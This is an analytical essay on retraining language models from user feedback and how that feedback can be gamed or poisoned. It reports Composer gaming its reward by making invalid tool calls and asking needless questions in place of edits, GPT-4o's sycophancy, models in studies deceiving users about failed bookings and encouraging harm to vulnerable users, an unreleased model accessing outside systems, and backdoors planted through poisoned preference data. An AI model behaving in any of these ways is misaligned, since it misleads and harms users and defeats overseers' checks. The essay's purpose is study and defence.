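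In 2026, Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new checkpoint if it finds no significant decline.

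Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the wait for a response was 10.3% shorter. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. They also report no comparison with DPO on the same reactions, so it is unclear how much the speed of the cycle contributed.

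### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Cursor's model Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files and run programs. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by keeping those examples in the data as failures.

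In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so code it did not write could not lower its score. The model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking them. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Over-refusal in safety training is much the same problem, because a model can avoid penalties by doing less.

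Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people with work to do will not accept a model that cheats. Their examples only partly support this. In both cases, Cursor made a mistake in how it converted users' behaviour into rewards, and more feedback of the same kind would have made the problem worse. Cursor caught the needless questions through monitoring and had to correct the reward.

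Users are also less reliable judges of safety than of code. A programmer keeping an edit is fairly good evidence that it was useful, but someone who wants help with a crime will be dissatisfied with a correct refusal and pleased with a harmful answer. A victim of prompt injection may not notice the attack. Users' reactions are probably more useful for finding needless refusals, since people with harmless requests have good reason to complain when they are refused.

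### The GPT-4o rollback

Users with harmless requests can still reward bad behaviour. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI regarded this as a possible safety problem because many people used ChatGPT for personal advice.

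OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. The model update combined several changes, including better use of the model's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

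A small change in the weight of users' ratings can reverse what a model learns. Suppose an honest answer scores one point more than a flattering one on the main reward, but two points less in users' ratings. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer leads by $0.8\times1-0.2\times2=0.4$. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and RL will make it more common.

OpenAI did not publish the real weights or an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It called its explanation an early assessment, so the ratings are a likely contributor but not a proven sole cause. Researchers have produced similar behaviour in laboratory studies by training models on users' approval.

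OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The standard tests generally gave good results, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward used, so it was unlikely to reveal that the feedback was misleading.

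OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. As with filters, the quickest remedy did not change the model's weights. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then, large numbers of people had already used the faulty one.

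### The cost of testing a model that keeps changing

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release even when metrics were good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. These changes are sensible, but the extra checks take time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Cursor's fastest rate would produce almost five new checkpoints a day, far too many for experts to spend much time testing each one.

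Automated tests are faster but can still take much longer than the training. If Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested each of their DPO runs once, they spent ten minutes training each model and nearly four hours testing it. A company with more computers could finish sooner by running the tests in parallel, but it would still have to pay for the computing.

Rare failures require especially extensive testing to measure. Suppose an update doubles a model's failure rate from 0.05%, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red, to 0.1%. A small test could easily find no failures in either version. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 47,000 attacks on each version, and each attack on an agent may involve many steps.

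Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a company runs 20 independent tests on each checkpoint, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a decline, 64% of unchanged checkpoints will fail at least one. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms but miss more real declines, which can accumulate. A loss of 0.1 percentage points per checkpoint is too small for most tests to detect, but at one checkpoint every five hours it would add up to about 14 points in a month. Testers should therefore compare each checkpoint with an older, thoroughly tested version as well as with the previous one.

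OpenAI already reserves its most demanding tests for some models. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the models it covers to be tested for dangerous capabilities, and its account of the GPT-4o episode describes extra adversarial testing for the most advanced models and for risky new products. Routine updates get fewer checks. The GPT-4o update seemed routine, but OpenAI concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch.

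In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that would require safety work before and during training as well as before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in these industries.

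卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises the main requirements of OpenAI's training safety guidelines. Staff and automated systems review the training data, adjust the judges that assign rewards and repair tasks that the model could solve by reward hacking. They also check whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, since that would make good test results less reassuring. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case then writes a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. The run also pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time.

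These rules should catch some of the failures described above. A review of the judges might have found the gap in Composer's reward, and the dissenting report would have given the GPT-4o testers who had doubts a formal way to object. But the reviews also take up senior people's time, and 卜 expects longer training cycles and higher costs. In August, OpenAI had already paused its largest planned RL run to strengthen its safeguards after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

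No company has published what it spends on testing each checkpoint, or how many harmful answers the delay from testing prevents or allows. A developer could not write a full safety case every five hours, but it could write one for a series of small updates if the reward and the source of the data stay the same and the policy's KL divergence from the last fully tested version stays below a set limit.

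Such a limit would be easy to check but could miss the most important changes. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a divergence of 5 on attacks would mean the model's behaviour on them had changed almost completely, yet it would add only 0.0005 to the average. The developer would still have to test every checkpoint separately on attacks, including new attacks.

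## Experiments with manipulated or misleading feedback

Frequent retraining on users' feedback helps only if the feedback rewards the right behaviour, which it did not in the GPT-4o update or in early versions of Cursor's reward. Researchers can study such failures more closely by simulating users or planting errors. Some simulated users sincerely approve of answers that harm them, while others try to corrupt the model. In either case, a small amount of bad feedback can teach the model the wrong behaviour, because most of the good feedback concerns other users or topics and so does not contradict it.

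### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users in four settings: a therapy chatbot, a booking assistant, advice on risky behaviour such as taking up smoking, and political questions. The training was semi-online. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to the users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs.

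The starting model behaved well in almost all of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot began to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. The booking assistant hit a technical error whenever it tried to book. Users disliked hearing about the error but could not see it themselves, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

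At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of these "gameable" users to as little as 2%. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users, while giving sound advice to nearly everyone else. It could distinguish the two groups by using notes in its prompt, which described some users as easily persuaded and others as independent. The effect persisted when the notes did not describe users as gullible.

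A made-up example shows why 2% of users can be enough. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and good advice 8. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 7.90, while one that encourages the gameable users and gives everyone else good advice averages 8.02. The gain is tiny, but feedback from the other 98% doesn't discourage this behaviour, because those users never see the harmful answers.

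Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, probably because the benchmarks contain none of the cues that trigger the behaviour. The model's reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

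No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues defend their simulated feedback as realistic only for certain minorities of users. A minority is enough for the model to learn manipulation, so this limitation is less serious than it sounds. Paid raters are safer in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

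### When a model's own habits protect it

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of these settings and replaced KTO with GRPO. The researchers trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. One judge model's prediction of each user's satisfaction served as the reward, and another judge model scored how harmful the answer was. The researchers measured how much more harmful a model was to gameable users than to the rest.

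They argue that a model's existing behaviour can protect it, because GRPO reinforces only answers that the model already gives. If safety training has made harmful encouragement very rare, the judge seldom has any to reward. The same limit prevents the model from learning to refuse when every answer in a group is unsafe, but here it helps keep the model safe.

The KTO runs weakened this protection by selecting answers with extreme ratings. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, each round collected 160 conversations and kept the ten best-rated and the ten worst-rated. A harmful answer that the model gives 1% of the time would appear once or twice among the 160. If it pleased the user, it could make up about a sixth of the positive examples. In a GRPO run, it would make up only 1% of the answers, although GRPO would give it a high advantage whenever it appeared.

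The best evidence for the argument comes from two 7-billion-parameter models that had been pretrained but not safety-trained. In the therapy setting, both became about as harmful to gameable users as the smallest chat models did. Safety-trained versions of the same size showed little or no such harm, so safety training protected the models where size alone did not. Eshuijs and colleagues also argue that off-policy RL and imitation bypass this protection. This is plausible, because a training set can contain harmful answers that the model would never write, but they tested neither method.

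The protection also depended heavily on the setting. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and the extra harm it did to gameable users. A negative correlation means larger models tended to be safer.

| Setting | Model's role | How a user's susceptibility shows | Correlation of size with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Therapist | Notes on the user's character | −0.84 |
| Advice on risky behaviour | General assistant | Tone of the message | +0.81 |
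| Political questions | General assistant | Tone of the message | +0.72 |

The political result is the least certain, because it depends a good deal on single models.

To find out why the direction changed, Eshuijs and colleagues altered the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from doing worse. Adding notes about vulnerable users had no reliable further effect. Larger models became nearly as safe as in the therapy setting only after the researchers also removed the difference in tone between the two groups' messages. Larger models are apparently better at responding to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but also better at detecting from the tone that someone wants agreement.

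The settings also differ in whether a safe answer can please the user. In the therapy setting, differences in harm explained only 5% of the variation in reward for gameable users, and answers that asked questions tended to score well. For political questions, agreement with the user explained 65% of the variation. These figures partly reflect which answers the models wrote. Still, developers can reduce the pressure towards harmful answers by ensuring that safe ones can also earn a high reward.

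It is hard to predict which models will learn harmful behaviour. In the therapy setting, Qwen1.5-4B showed no extra harm to gameable users for the first half of its training, then became more harmful to them than the two smaller Qwen models. Most safety benchmarks failed to predict the outcome, and a sycophancy benchmark predicted it reliably only in the advice setting.

The runs were also short. Each model wrote about 1,500 answers to gameable users, so a harmful answer with a probability of one in 1,000 would have appeared once or twice. In a commercial run with a million such answers, it would appear about 1,000 times, and a judge that gave it high scores could reinforce it many times. A model that rarely gives harmful answers at the start of training may therefore just take longer to learn them.

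### Votes from hostile users

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what a malicious user with no special access could change in a model through ordinary prompts and votes. In the simulation, the attacker chooses the prompts and the votes, but the model writes every answer. The main tests used Zephyr-7B, trained with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 of them hostile.

After the attack, the model endorsed false claims about an invented animal on 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%. It also wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so routine testing would probably have missed both problems.

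The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share. With false financial news, 100 hostile votes had a statistically significant effect. When Hillel and colleagues diluted the hostile votes with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. They suggest that ordinary feedback does little to counteract consistent votes on one topic because it concerns other matters. A similar explanation fits the gameable users.

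Open-ended answers about invented facts and false news were much harder to shift. The model went back to its original answers in most of these tests, and in a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. It seems easier to move a model between two things it already does, such as secure and insecure coding, than to teach it something new. The effect was much smaller with DPO, at 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers, although Hillel and colleagues call it comparable. They did not test whether votes could weaken refusals, and a commercial system might have filters that their simulation lacked.

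The model wrote all the answers here too, so training on its own answers did not protect it. A user who chooses the prompts can influence those answers considerably. Freezing the model's weights does not remove the danger either. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) points out that corrupted feedback can also persist in the written lessons that some systems store alongside a frozen model.

### Corrupted preference pairs

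An attacker may also be one of the people hired to compare answers. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data and trained three 7-billion-parameter models on the altered data. In most tests they tried to plant a backdoor, which makes a model give harmful answers when a secret phrase appears and behave normally otherwise. The table shows the approximate share of pairs that had to be corrupted for each attack.

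| Attack | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, pairs picked at random | 4–5% | 4–5% |
| Backdoor, pairs specially selected | 0.5% | Selection did not help |
| General harmfulness, pairs specially selected | 25% | Not tested |

The PPO figures come mainly from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). Rando and Tramèr found that corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the secret phrase was present. The policy trained against that reward model was harder to corrupt, and the backdoor reliably survived both stages only when about 5% of the data was corrupted. In PPO, the reward model scores the policy's new answers, so the attacker cannot label them and the error has to pass through a second round of learning. Less corruption was enough when the models trained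 for longer or when the attack covered a single harmful topic.

DPO and PPO were about equally vulnerable to random corruption, and the 0.5% attack does not show that DPO is eight or ten times as easy to corrupt. That attack requires detailed access to a similar model trained on clean data, which an ordinary rater would not have. The selected pairs also differed between models, with almost no overlap between Llama 2 and the other two, and the effect varied. On Llama 2, GPT-4 rated the harm about as high as with 4% random corruption. On Mistral and Gemma, a reward model rated it only about half as high. Nobody in these studies designed an equally specialised attack on PPO, so PPO may seem more robust partly because the attacks on it were weaker.

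### Filters, caps and delays

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to remove corrupted feedback before training with three kinds of automatic filter, developed mostly for image classifiers. None reliably found the corrupted pairs. Discarding the 10% of the data with the lowest loss worked best, removing about 60% of the specially selected corrupted pairs but missing most of the others.

Williams and colleagues got better, though not reliable, results by having GPT-4o mini discard conversations in which the model behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. This often reduced harm, but the model could still learn from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, it stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to detect. Mixing in safety data was less effective. Even when it made up 75%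 of the training examples, it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, but it improved benchmark scores, making the model look safer than it was.

A small amount of trusted feedback may be more useful than a large amount of general safety data. *CleanRM* (2026) reports that reward models memorise the errors in noisy feedback and that GRPO then passes those errors on to the policy. *CleanRM* uses a few clean examples to correct the reward model. In the published examples, models trained this way refused jailbreaks that succeeded against models trained with ordinary reward models, but these are individual cases rather than success rates.

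Limits on each user's influence have to cap the number of votes rather than their share of the total. A rule that no user may supply more than 1% of the feedback would be useless, since 1% of a million votes is 10,000, far more than Hillel and colleagues needed for their attack. With a cap of five votes per account in each round of training, an attacker would need 20 accounts to cast 100 votes in a round. That would stop a casual attacker but perhaps not an organised group. Rando and Tramèr suggest limiting influence in another way, by having one person write the prompt and a different person rank the answers. A company could do something similar by having a second person judge a sample of its users' votes.

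If developers wait before using a vote, they may learn how things turned out. A customer who thanked the assistant for a booking would probably take back the thanks after discovering that the booking did not exist. Waiting would help less with people who stay pleased with harmful advice.

Delaying the release instead gives testers more time, but this helps only if their tests can detect the damage. General benchmarks missed it in both vote experiments. Williams and colleagues found that a language model reading conversations like those in training could recognise the more obvious harm but sometimes missed subtler manipulation. None of these studies tested a cap or a delay directly, so the case for them is based on how the attacks work.

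### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Developers can also change the loss so that a wrong label does less damage. Once the policy has learned something sensible, the misranked pairs that dominate ordinary DPO's updates include many of the mislabelled ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, add a noise term $\xi$ for each pair, which lets the training treat a label as a mistake. Let $d=\beta\,[g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)]$ be the usual DPO margin. Leaving aside their separate corrections for long answers and reward hacking, the loss on one pair is

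$$\min_{\xi}\;\Big(-\log\sigma(d+\xi)+\lambda|\xi|\Big).$$

The penalty $\lambda$ makes it costly to explain labels away. For $\lambda$ below 1, the best noise term is

$$\xi=\max\big(0,\;\log(1/\lambda-1)-d\big),$$

so it is zero unless the policy disagrees strongly enough with the label. Substituting this back shows what the change does. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight in the update is $\sigma(-d)$, which approaches 1 for a badly misranked pair. In the new loss, the weight can never exceed $\lambda$. For example, a pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95 in ordinary DPO and 0.7 with $\lambda=0.7$.

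The cap treats a false label the same way as a correct one that the policy has yet to learn. If a new jailbreak fools the policy, the loss will also limit the weight of an accurate label on it. A low $\lambda$ would therefore protect against corruption but slow learning from rare, accurate labels.

The theory treats corruption similarly in the method's online and offline versions. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the policy's shortfall contains $\sqrt{(1+C)/N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs and $C$ is the total size of the label errors. The bound keeps shrinking as data accumulate if $C$ stays small. But if a fixed percentage of labels is wrong, $C$ grows in proportion to $N$, and more feedback of the same quality does little to improve the bound.

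The practical gains so far are modest. In an offline test on general prompts, the full method won 7.6% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4, against 6.3% for ordinary DPO. The correction for corrupted labels alone won 7.0%. The test did not measure safety or resistance to deliberate attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses attackers who can reverse a limited number of labels, and notes that such defences already existed for online RLHF but not for offline training.

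### Auditing a dataset or correcting a live channel

People can inspect a fixed dataset before any model learns from it, but a small share of poisoned pairs is easy to miss. Poisoning 0.5% of Anthropic's harmlessness data would affect about 212 of its 42,537 pairs, so an auditor who read 1,000 pairs at random would see about five of them. Those five would be hard to pick out from some 250 other doubtful cases, because Rando and Tramèr's reward model disagreed with about a quarter of the human labels even without any attack. A strange phrase that recurs in prompts is easier to spot, and Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend checking prompts for tampering.

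Every model trained on the dataset can learn the errors that remain after the audit. Online RL has the same problem if its judge was trained on the dataset and is never updated.

A live feedback channel can correct such mistakes and supply information that a frozen judge lacks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that feedback helped models fix more of the problems in their answers, but a judge model preferred the versions written without it. A company that replaced its users with a judge would lose that information.

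But a live channel also gives attackers repeated chances. Someone who votes on a deployed model can examine the next release and adjust, whereas someone who corrupts a fixed dataset has to guess what will work. Frequent releases speed up these attempts, but they also make the cause of a bad change easier to trace, because each checkpoint adds only a small batch of feedback. To trace it, the developer must notice the change and have kept the records.

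Live feedback is safest when developers can check it without trusting whoever sent it. If someone invents a report of a prompt injection, for example, Google's staff should be unable to reproduce the attack. A thumbs-up cannot be checked this way, so for safety training it makes more sense to use votes to find conversations worth examining than to use them directly as a reward.
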